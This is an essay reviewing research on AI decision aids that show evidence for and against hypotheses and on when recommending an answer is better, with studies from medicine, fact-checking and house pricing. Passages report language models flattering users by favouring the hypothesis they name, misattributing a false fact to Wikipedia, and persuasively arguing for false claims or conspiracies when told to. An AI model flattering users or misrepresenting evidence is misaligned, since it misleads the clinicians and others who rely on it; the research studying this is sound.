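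Some clinicians stick with their own answer too often. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Their index of self-anchoring compares the odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer with the odds of rightly switching to the AI's. The index was 6.94 for reading MRI scans, and they conclude that self-anchoring undermined the AI's potential benefit there.

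*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in a task without a single right answer. In the study, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, managed a simulated portfolio of funds for a cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two assistants in random order. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked for a written plan and commented on it, for example by warning that two funds overlapped.

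People followed the recommending assistant's suggestions in 45% of trades, and departed from the written plan in 23% of those made with the commenting assistant. Both assistants led people to spread their money more widely, the commenting one slightly more across countries and the recommending one slightly more across industries. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

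People who were still making up their minds found the comments useful, but those who had worked out a detailed plan mostly dismissed them. One admitted treating the comments as noise because "you just want to believe in your belief". Another had been "looking for sentences confirming my strategy".

The recommendations had a different drawback. Eighteen of the 21 people felt confident in their decisions after getting them, but only nine were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. With comments on their own plans, 14 felt confident and 14 were satisfied. Eleven people preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments.

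### What to ask for, and what to show next

The evidence favours asking people for their thoughts first, but the benefit is modest. Both the radiologists and the skin-study participants showed some sign of relying more on the AI when it came first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order in all three clinical studies, though the AI-first group did somewhat better on the final decision in the tool-to-teammate trial. Asking first therefore mainly helps people avoid following the system's mistakes, but it also leads them to miss some of its corrections.

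People would probably defend their first answer less if the system asked for possibilities ("What are you considering, and what else could it be?") instead of a verdict ("What is your diagnosis?"). None of these experiments compared such wordings, so this is an inference from the investors, who benefited most from feedback while their plans were unfinished. It also fits a suggestion in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the skin study, that people give a hypothesis first and the AI then point out other conditions to consider.

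The system should then give reasons that bear on the user's answer, including the evidence against it and the evidence for the strongest alternative. A flag that only signals disagreement is easy to ignore, as the radiologists showed. But an aid that always argues against the user could be just as one-sided as a recommendation. Reicherts and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ma and colleagues compared recommendations, a balanced list of points for and against each answer, and arguments against the user's choice. Each approach had advantages and drawbacks.

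Giving a short list also takes less time than writing a full explanation. The investors spent more than eight minutes writing each plan, and about twice as long on the whole task as they did with recommendations. Choosing two or three diagnoses from a menu would take seconds, which is more practical in a busy clinic.

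## Can language models give fair evidence on both sides?

The decision aids that calculate their evidence work from a fixed list of hypotheses, such as EvaSKan's seven skin diagnoses. With a language model, a doctor can type in any diagnosis or treatment plan and ask what counts for and against it. Yin and colleagues name one such system, by Ermellino and colleagues, in which a language model gives the points for and against in conversation.

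One drawback of language models is that they don't measure the strength of evidence. The house-price tool that Le and colleagues built grades a fact as strong evidence using a ratio calculated from data. A language model's judgment that a finding is strong evidence may be good, but it doesn't come from a count of cases.

### Choosing hypotheses and finding sources

A language model can write arguments from what it learned in training, but many systems have it search for sources first. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that takes a written account of a patient and searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. One of the paper's cases is a 22-year-old student with worsening anxiety and severe sleep problems who has gone from one cup of coffee a day to five.

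SCEPTER's language model proposes three hypotheses. For this student, they are that caffeine is making the symptoms worse, that adding therapy for insomnia to therapy for anxiety would help, and that the underlying problem is attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Bâra and Oprea want this variety because an experienced clinician will already have thought of the most likely diagnoses. But all three hypotheses could be true at once, so evidence for one need not count against the others, and a tool for choosing between diagnoses would need competing hypotheses.

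The model then writes three search queries for each hypothesis, and the system collects up to 30 papers per query. These searches can make the evidence one-sided, because a search for "insomnia therapy reduces anxiety" will tend to find papers by people who expected that result. SCEPTER also ranks the papers by how closely they match a description of the case. That description includes the clinician's initial hypothesis, so papers on that hypothesis presumably move up the list. A separate search for evidence against each hypothesis would help.

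A model can't weigh evidence that the search misses. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked ChatGPT whether each of 200 claims was true, after giving it ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. It was right 80.4% of the time when the paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence, 67.6% when they didn't, and 59.5% when it was given no paragraphs.

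### Extracting findings and taking sides

SCEPTER's model next breaks each abstract into individual findings and records which paper each came from. Its instructions are to report only what the abstract states. In an average case, the search finds 576 papers, the system keeps 53, and the model extracts 69 findings.

Models don't always follow such instructions. For example, Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why it was true that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia". A link to the source helps a reader catch this error only if the reader follows it.

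The model also has to classify each finding as supporting or opposing the hypothesis. SCEPTER records the type of relationship, such as "increases", "decreases" or "no effect", and its published rule lists "decreases" among the opposing types. Taken literally, the rule would count a trial in which therapy decreased anxiety as evidence against the hypothesis that therapy helps.

A model can cite the same sentence as evidence both for and against a claim. *Show me the evidence* includes the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy it took to build. One document denies that a professor ever said this. The model listed the denial as contradicting the claim, then listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", from the same sentence, as agreeing with it. The researchers had asked the model to explain its certainty, and those words may have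 affected it. But they don't give a reader evidence for the claim, because they are part of a denial.

### Grading the strength

For each finding, SCEPTER's model scores the quality of the research, and the system multiplies that score by a weight for the type of study. The weight is 1.00 for a meta-analysis, 0.90 for a randomised trial, 0.35 for a case report and 0.25 for an expert's opinion. These weights are a sensible guide to which findings to believe, but unlike a likelihood ratio, they don't measure how well a finding separates two hypotheses. For example, an excellent study might show that people with anxiety disorders sleep badly. If people with ADHD sleep just as badly, the study doesn't help anyone choose between the two diagnoses.

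Two of SCEPTER's summary scores could also mislead a reader. Its "evidence support score" for a hypothesis is

score = 1 − 1 / (1 + (n + 1.5 × r) / 10)

where n is the number of papers kept and r is the number of those from the last five years. Twenty recent papers give 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, whether they confirm the hypothesis or refute it. The score measures how much people have studied the question.

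The "consensus score" is the share of findings that point in the more common direction, and it ignores the weights. Five case reports for a hypothesis and one meta-analysis against it would score 5/6, or 0.83, and be labelled "supportive".

SCEPTER's most useful feature for evaluative AI is that it lists conflicting findings instead of averaging them. It found about six conflicting pairs per case, but that number depends heavily on how strict the test for relevant papers is. In the student's case, a stricter test raised the number of conflicts from one to eight.

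Five psychologists at a university counselling centre rated SCEPTER's output for up to 150 cases each. They gave its presentation of contradictory findings 4.9 out of 5 and the time saved 5.0. These ratings are opinions, and Bâra and Oprea did not test whether the psychologists made better decisions or whether the advice was right. SCEPTER ends with about three recommendations per case, so it is closer to a recommender that shows its sources than to the tool Miller proposed.

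### Arguing for something false

A model told to give evidence for and against a claim will usually give both, even when all the good evidence is on one side. Si and colleagues tested how this affects people. They recruited 80 people online and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to fool readers. The "for and against" group saw ChatGPT's arguments that the claim was true and that it was false side by side, with no verdict. The table shows the share of correct judgments, split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on the claim.

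| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation, with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing people both sides greatly reduced their over-reliance on ChatGPT. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT was wrong. But it fell by 14 percentage points on claims where ChatGPT was right, because people no longer had a verdict to follow and the case for the wrong side was sometimes convincing.

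ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. Weighting the two columns by that rate gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for the group that saw both sides, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for one explanation and 73% for the Wikipedia paragraphs. On these figures, people are more accurate with both sides than with a single explanation only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. Similarly, in the house-price and income experiments, hiding the answer helped only when the answer was often wrong.

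Showing both sides was not significantly better than showing the paragraphs for either kind of claim, but groups of 16 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The paragraphs took longer to read, at 2.5 minutes per claim compared with 1.0 for a single explanation.

Some of the forced arguments were easy to see through. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. When told to refute it, ChatGPT argued that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted "more than 13".

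When people who had seen both sides explained their judgments, 41.8% of their explanations were about which side was more convincing. Judging this way works well if the true side is easier to argue for, but poorly if the model writes equally well for both. In another 26.9%, the two sides gave the same answer. ChatGPT had not argued for both sides as instructed, which helped people by showing them that there was little to say for the other side.

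Newer models are better writers and probably produce fewer arguments as weak as the one about Neptune. That makes false balance more dangerous. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it. Each person heard only one side, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people saw both. But it gives little reason to expect that a false case will look weaker because it is false.

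A better design would let the model enter "no good evidence found" on either side. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a research agent that analyses datasets without human users. The agent keeps several competing hypotheses and marks each one as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. An evaluative tool could use the same labels.

### Leaning towards the user

Language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a particular risk for evaluative AI, because the user begins by naming a hypothesis. In the trial described earlier, a language model often repeated the diagnoses that clinicians had pasted in with the case. Similarly, a doctor who asks about pneumonia might get a longer list of evidence for pneumonia than a colleague who asks about heart failure in the same patient.

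The wording of the request may help. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compares a model replying to a user's objection in conversation with a model judging several answers. The tasks are similar, but models behave differently in them. A tool could therefore ask the model to compare a list of diagnoses without revealing which one the doctor had picked, then show the doctor the relevant part of the result.

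### Documents a click away

*Show me the evidence* tested what happens when people can check the sources themselves. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same screen. One group saw no explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which was meant to point out where the documents agreed or conflicted. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

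Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

Explanations partly replaced reading, though. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. A language model's summary of the evidence may have the same effect in an evaluative tool, so errors in the summary matter even when users can check the sources.

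The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. It also measured whether people accepted the AI's verdict, not whether they judged the claims correctly. The researchers had planned to ask participants whether each claim was true, but in pilot sessions people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. So they asked participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The pilot result is more interesting for Miller's purposes, although only a few people took part.

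The researchers also hid the sources' names to avoid bias. Participants tried to guess which documents were reliable, and some trusted those with more statistics. Readers could make the same mistake with two columns written by a language model, since the model can copy a precise figure from a poor study as easily as from a good one.

### Calculating with arguments

One way to make a model's evidence more orderly is to have it write and score the arguments, then leave the conclusion to a fixed formula. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, do this for claims that are true or false. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The formula combines the strengths on each side as

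combined strength = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) × …

where a, b and so on are the strengths of the separate arguments. It then takes the difference between the two sides. If the supporting side is stronger, the claim's starting score moves up by that fraction of the distance to 1. If the opposing side is stronger, the score falls by that fraction of its value. Two equal sides leave it unchanged.

One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model gave a score of 0.85 to the argument that the works were controversial and 0.70 to an opposing argument that precise historical records were not available. The final score was 0.75, so the system answered "true".

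The two sides differ by only 0.15. To end at 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.75. From a neutral start of 0.5, it would have reached only about 0.58. The final score therefore comes mostly from the model's initial opinion. The opposing argument is also poor, because a lack of records is a reason to be unsure, not evidence that there was no ban.

The formula also doesn't account for repetition. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument of strength 0.6 on each side, which cancel out. If the model then writes the supporting argument three times in different words, that side's strength becomes 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94, and the claim rises to about 0.67. Yin and colleagues want any ranking method to guarantee that extra supporting evidence never lowers a hypothesis's position. That is reasonable when evidence is scarce, but a language model can produce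 any number of supporting arguments.

A strength of these methods is that people can correct them. If a user lowers the score of a bad argument, the conclusion changes predictably, whereas a chatbot may ignore the correction. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) extends this to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines, writes arguments for and against each treatment, and states when each argument applies. One argument against a treatment, for example, applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. The system keeps the arguments that apply to the patient and uses them to score each treatment. If a doctor corrects an argument, the correction carries over to every later patient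 it applies to.

Comparing treatments suits Miller's proposal better than judging a true-or-false claim, because each treatment has its own case for and against. Guidelines also limit what the model can invent. The system still produces recommendations, and Dejl and colleagues compared its performance with that of other programs but did not measure its effect on doctors.

### Several readings of the same patient

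*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows clinicians where interpretations of a person's data conflict. The system uses phone-sensor data and short questionnaires to estimate how the person's mental health will change over about two weeks. Four agents, all running on the same language model, look separately at depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. Each writes its interpretation, with the evidence that supports or weakens it, before seeing the others. Another agent combines the four interpretations into an overall assessment. The four agents can object to the result, and their objections stay visible on the screen.

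Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians each reviewed four cases, two with CHORAL and two with a single model that did the whole job at once. They rated both systems out of 7.

| Help with … | Single model | CHORAL | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| Finding grounds to challenge the system | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
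| Deciding which concerns come first | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 | No |

One clinician said they could now say "this interpretation is too strong for the evidence we have" instead of vaguely disagreeing. Miller hopes evidence will help people in this way. Others said they would not have time to read the agents' discussion during a visit and wanted to see only the disagreements, the changes and the open questions.

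The study measured ratings, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians challenged the right things. They had many errors to challenge, since only 29% of CHORAL's warnings that someone would get worse came true. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as that of a rule that always predicts no change, though it caught 40% of the deteriorations, all of which that rule misses. One clinician felt more comfortable "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles". Koh and colleagues caution against this kind of reassurance, because agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes.

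The four interpretations also do not compete in Miller's sense, since a student can both be depressed and sleep badly. The cases came from data on college students, not psychiatric patients, and the clinicians always saw an overall assessment.

### Measuring balance and faithfulness

When nine good studies support a treatment and one doesn't, a fair display of the evidence will be longer on one side. Designers can test for balance, for example, by running the same case twice and changing only the diagnosis that the user claims to suspect. The evidence on each diagnosis should stay the same, and any difference is a measure of sycophancy.

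The other way is to check the model's grades against known answers. Suppose a model finds "strong" support for 80 of 100 true hypotheses and for 60 of 100 false ones. The likelihood ratio of the word "strong" is then 80/60, or about 1.3, which is not significant on Le and colleagues' scale. A model that can build a strong case for anything would have a ratio of 1. Studies of firearms examiners' error rates work the same way. This test would restore some of the measurement that is lost with language models, but only for the "for" column as a whole, not for each point in it.

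*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines faithfulness as how closely an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer, and separates it from plausibility (whether the explanation makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them). The argument-scoring methods are faithful in this sense because the formula uses only the displayed arguments and their scores. But the 0.85 in the Kepler example still came from a model whose workings nobody can see.

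A tool that doesn't give an answer has no reasoning behind one to explain, so it matters more whether its points match their sources. Koh and colleagues found that CHORAL cited 89% of the available kinds of data, compared with 70% for the single model, and that almost none of its citations pointed to a record that didn't exist. But a valid citation can accompany a wrong statement, as a citation of Joe Torre's Wikipedia page would have done. Chen and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each claim went beyond its evidence. This takes little effort, but the judge may have the same blind spots as the writer, so people would need to check a sample by hand.

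### Miller's full loop

No study seems to have tested a language model on the full process that Miller proposed, in which users start with their own hypothesis and reach a decision without being given a verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants saw both sides without a verdict, but the researchers chose the claims, and the only options were true and false. The word-puzzle experiment that Miller co-authored also used a language model's output without a recommendation, but it too had only two possible answers. SCEPTER, CHORAL and the glioblastoma system cover more options, but all end with an assessment or a recommendation.

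Researchers still need to run an experiment in which clinicians type in their own diagnoses over several rounds, and then score the clinicians' decisions. One comparison group should get a plain recommendation from the same model. Another should use an ordinary search engine, since ten unedited paragraphs from Wikipedia did about as well as ChatGPT's two-sided arguments.

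## When should a system recommend after all?

The main objection to evaluative AI is that the system's answer is evidence, and often the most useful evidence the user could get. If a skin-cancer model gives a 38% probability of melanoma, that figure summarizes everything the model found in the photograph. An evaluative tool shows the doctor the individual findings but not that figure.

Users can often work out a hidden recommendation themselves. In the house-price tool that Le and colleagues built, they can do this by adding up the bars for each price, so hiding the recommendation only means that some people get the sum wrong.

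Jessica Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from an explanation if they already knew the facts of a case and how such facts relate to outcomes, because the software makes the explanation from those same facts. Real people use the facts imperfectly, so an explanation can still help them. But it helps only indirectly, whereas the probability that a prediction is correct bears directly on their decision.

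The strongest objection to recommending is that the system's answer may repeat what the user already knows. If a doctor has noticed a fever and the system's answer is based on the same fever, treating that answer as separate evidence counts the fever twice. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this mistake can leave people with worse decisions than they would have made alone. If the system lists fever as evidence, the doctor can at least spot the overlap. But this is a reason to show the evidence along with the answer rather than to hide the answer.

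Evidence also takes time to read. In the word-puzzle experiment, people who explored the evidence took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate. At that rate, a doctor would spend about 33 more minutes on a hundred cases.

### The break-even point

The results of the house-price experiment, in which the model was right half the time, can be used to estimate when hiding the model's recommendation stops helping, though Le and colleagues did not make this estimate. People agreed with a correct model 82.2% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 75.6% when they saw only evidence. They disagreed with a wrong model 26.1% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 46.7% when they saw only evidence.

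Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, and s the share of departures from a wrong model that land on the right answer. Then

correct with a recommendation = 0.822 × a + 0.261 × s × (1 − a)

correct with evidence = 0.756 × a + 0.467 × s × (1 − a)

If people always choose correctly when they depart from a wrong model (s = 1), recommending and showing evidence tie when the model is right about 76% of the time. If people choose correctly in only half of those cases (s = 0.5), the two designs tie at about 61%. This could happen because someone who correctly rejects "medium" can still choose wrongly between "low" and "high". Recommending does better when the model's accuracy is above the tie point. The table uses s = 1, which favours showing evidence.

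| Model's accuracy | People with a recommendation | People with evidence | Always accepting the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 61% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| 70% | 65% | 67% | 70% |
| 80% | 71% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 77% | 73% | 90% |

The last column shows that once the model is right more than about 66% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would do better than the average person in either group.

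The calculation assumes that the four rates don't change with the model's accuracy, but they probably do. Participants didn't know how often the model was wrong, and people who learned that a system was right 90% of the time would presumably defer to it more. The rates are also uncertain. The 6.6-point gap in agreement with a correct model has a margin of error of about 5 points, which alone could put the tie anywhere from 63% to 94% accuracy.

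It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following a wrong answer were three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the break-even point would rise from 76% to 90%.

### When the system is better than its users

The pattern extends beyond house prices. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. When AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54, and when people were better alone, adding AI raised it by 0.46.

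Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that tested people and an AI on two tasks. The two together outperformed either alone only on the task where people were more accurate than the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

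People may also need a chance to learn when to trust the system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies. In studies that told people whether their answers were right, explanations were associated with the human and AI together outperforming the better of the two alone. In studies without that feedback, explanations were associated with the pair doing worse than the better one alone. Something other than feedback may explain this, since the comparison is between different studies. Still, explanations or evidence probably won't teach doctors much if their hospital never tells them how their cases turned out.

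### Mammograms

Breast screening is a strong case for recommending. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI sorted the mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

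Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and AI reduced the radiologists' workload. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

By these figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers, some of which might not have caused symptoms for years.

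No group in the trial worked with evidence alone, so we can't tell from it whether evidence would have done worse. But it is hard to see how radiologists would have used evidence alone in screening. Fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, so radiologists weighing findings for and against it would have spent nearly all that effort on healthy women. Deciding which mammograms need a second reader is itself a recommendation, and a list of findings for and against cancer can't replace it. Miller's stated scope doesn't settle whether a system should recommend here, because these decisions are both high-stakes and made at scale.

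### Does a doctor's review make the AI worse?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably do better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing, and managing chronic disease. They write that a doctor who checks the AI's work "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

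In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel imagines an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes one error in 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches that error but wrongly overrules two of the 999 correct answers doubles the number of errors from one to two.

Their evidence includes the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning in the trial, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

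But how doctors and the model work together seems to matter a good deal. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the JAMA study, with a model that compared its analysis with the doctor's, and the doctors did nearly as well as the AI alone. This weakens the JAMA argument but doesn't refute it.

Most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients, but some comes from real care. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that a Cedars-Sinai system recommended the best treatment in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. But Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where a language model improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans without reducing treatment failures. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Two of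 these four writers have commercial interests in AI medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) identifies Neal Khosla as chief executive of Curai Health and Vinod Khosla as an investor in Curai and OpenAI.

However, newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the studies probably understate what AI can do. If the article is right about a task, evaluative AI is the wrong remedy because it leaves more of the decision to the human, who is weaker at that task. But the article's argument is equally a case against recommendations that a doctor has to approve.

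### Evidence first, answer later

The simplest compromise between hiding the answer and imposing it is to show the evidence, let the user decide, and then reveal the system's answer. This works only if people change their minds at the right times. The radiologists in the dog X-ray study revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. If the house-price participants had done the same, their score, which tied with that of participants given a recommendation, would have risen only from 76% to 77%.

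The trauma doctors were more discriminating, switching more often when the recommendation that contradicted them was right than when it was wrong. If people switched at the doctors' rates, showing the evidence first and the answer later would work better than recommending immediately, unless the system was right more than about 94% of the time. This estimate combines data from surgeons and from people pricing houses, so it shows only that the compromise could work well.

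*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people keep giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output and their own assessment together than when they considered them one after the other.

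### A short list instead of an answer

Another compromise is to list the plausible answers using conformal prediction, as Zheng and colleagues did in their skin-cancer prototype. The designer runs the model on cases with known answers and records the probability it gave each correct answer. Suppose that probability was above 20% in nine cases out of ten. On a new case, the program lists every option above 20%, and the list will include the right answer about 90% of the time, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. For the lesion with probabilities of 38%, 34% and 21%, the program would list melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. If the model gave melanoma a probability of 95%, the program would list only melanoma.

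In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal lists of possible answers on 450 people, who identified objects in briefly flashed photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal list. People with the conformal lists were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks, but not consistently faster.

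People did best when the list had one item, which is a recommendation. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than people with a list. On the emotion task, people with conformal lists were right 59.1% of the time, and the model alone was right 67.2% of the time.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a list also doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Miller would leave that out on purpose, but a doctor given three unranked diagnoses without evidence has little to go on. A list therefore seems more useful as the starting point for an evaluative display than as a replacement for one.

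Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, required people to choose from a list of options narrowed by an AI. Their 1,600 participants played a game in which they fought a wildfire by choosing which burning tile to deal with next. The AI scored every tile, and players could choose only those with scores close enough to the best. An allowed gap of zero would leave only the AI's top choice, while the maximum gap would let the player choose any burning tile. The researchers designed an algorithm to search for the gap that produced the best results.

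Players with this help did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the AI. So a person can improve on a stronger system, at least when the system limits how bad the person's choices can be. Miller's shortlist, which highlights diagnoses within 20 points of the most likely one, works in nearly the same way, but the doctor can choose a diagnosis outside it. That freedom matters in medicine because a compulsory list that omitted the right diagnosis would prevent the doctor from making it.

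### Recommending only when confident

A system can also give its answer when it is confident and evidence when it is not. The break-even point then applies to each group of cases separately. Suppose a system is confident about 70 of 100 cases and right on 95% of them, but right on only 60% of the other 30. With the house-price rates, and again taking s = 1, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Correct out of 100 |
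|---|---|
| Evidence on every case | 71 |
| Recommendation on every case | 74 |
| Recommendation when confident, evidence otherwise | 75 |
| System decides every case | 85 |
| System decides when confident, people with evidence decide the rest | 86 |

Choosing between evidence and a recommendation makes a difference of a few cases, compared with ten or more for letting the system decide the cases where its confidence is high, because people in the house-price study rejected so many correct answers. Experts would probably reject fewer.

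*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied online fact-checking and found it best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from automation. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), a program assigned each of 324 chest X-rays to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI. This scored only 0.025 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than using the best one of those options for every X-ray, even with radiologists' time treated as free.

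Leaving uncertain cases to people helps only if they can judge those cases well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions in an experiment, because people struggled with the same cases the AI did. The system's confidence also has to be lower when it is likely to be wrong. In the house-price study, half of the confident predictions were wrong by design, so a system that made recommendations whenever it was that confident would be wrong half the time.

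### Accountability

So far the comparison has counted only correct decisions, but someone also has to be accountable for the wrong ones. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The head of the American Medical Association told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". Emanuel agrees that nobody has settled who would be liable for an autonomous system's mistakes.

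This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but not much of a reason to hide the system's recommendation. A doctor can take responsibility for accepting a recommendation if they have time to check it and are really free to refuse it. The trauma doctors feared they lacked that freedom, and Mastrianni and colleagues want clear liability policies when hospitals adopt such tools.

Accountability is a stronger reason to show evidence. A commenter on Hullman's post gives the example of a loan officer whose AI rejects an applicant because transgender people have less job security. The prediction might be accurate, but an officer who saw the reason could refuse to act on it. Accuracy scores would count that refusal as a mistake if the applicant later defaulted. Similarly, a patient may accept a worse chance of survival to avoid an operation, and a recommendation without evidence gives the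 doctor and patient nothing to discuss.

### Learning and retained skill

Another argument for showing people evidence instead of a recommendation is that people who always receive the answer may lose the ability to find it themselves. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to some endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Emanuel and colleagues expect such deskilling to put AI further ahead of doctors, but a supporter of evaluative AI could argue that it is why doctors should be made to keep weighing the evidence.

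Emanuel concedes that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Outages alone are a small consideration. If recommendations lowered doctors' unaided accuracy by ten percentage points, and the system was down 2% of the time, outages would lead to about one more wrong decision in every 500. Doctors' skill matters much more for catching the system's mistakes, which they may have to do on any working day.

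It is still unclear whether evaluative AI preserves skill, since the nutrition and health-claim experiments on learning had mixed results. Hospitals could also protect skills by having doctors handle some cases unaided and then telling them the outcome. This would reduce accuracy somewhat on those cases, but the system could still give recommendations on all the others.
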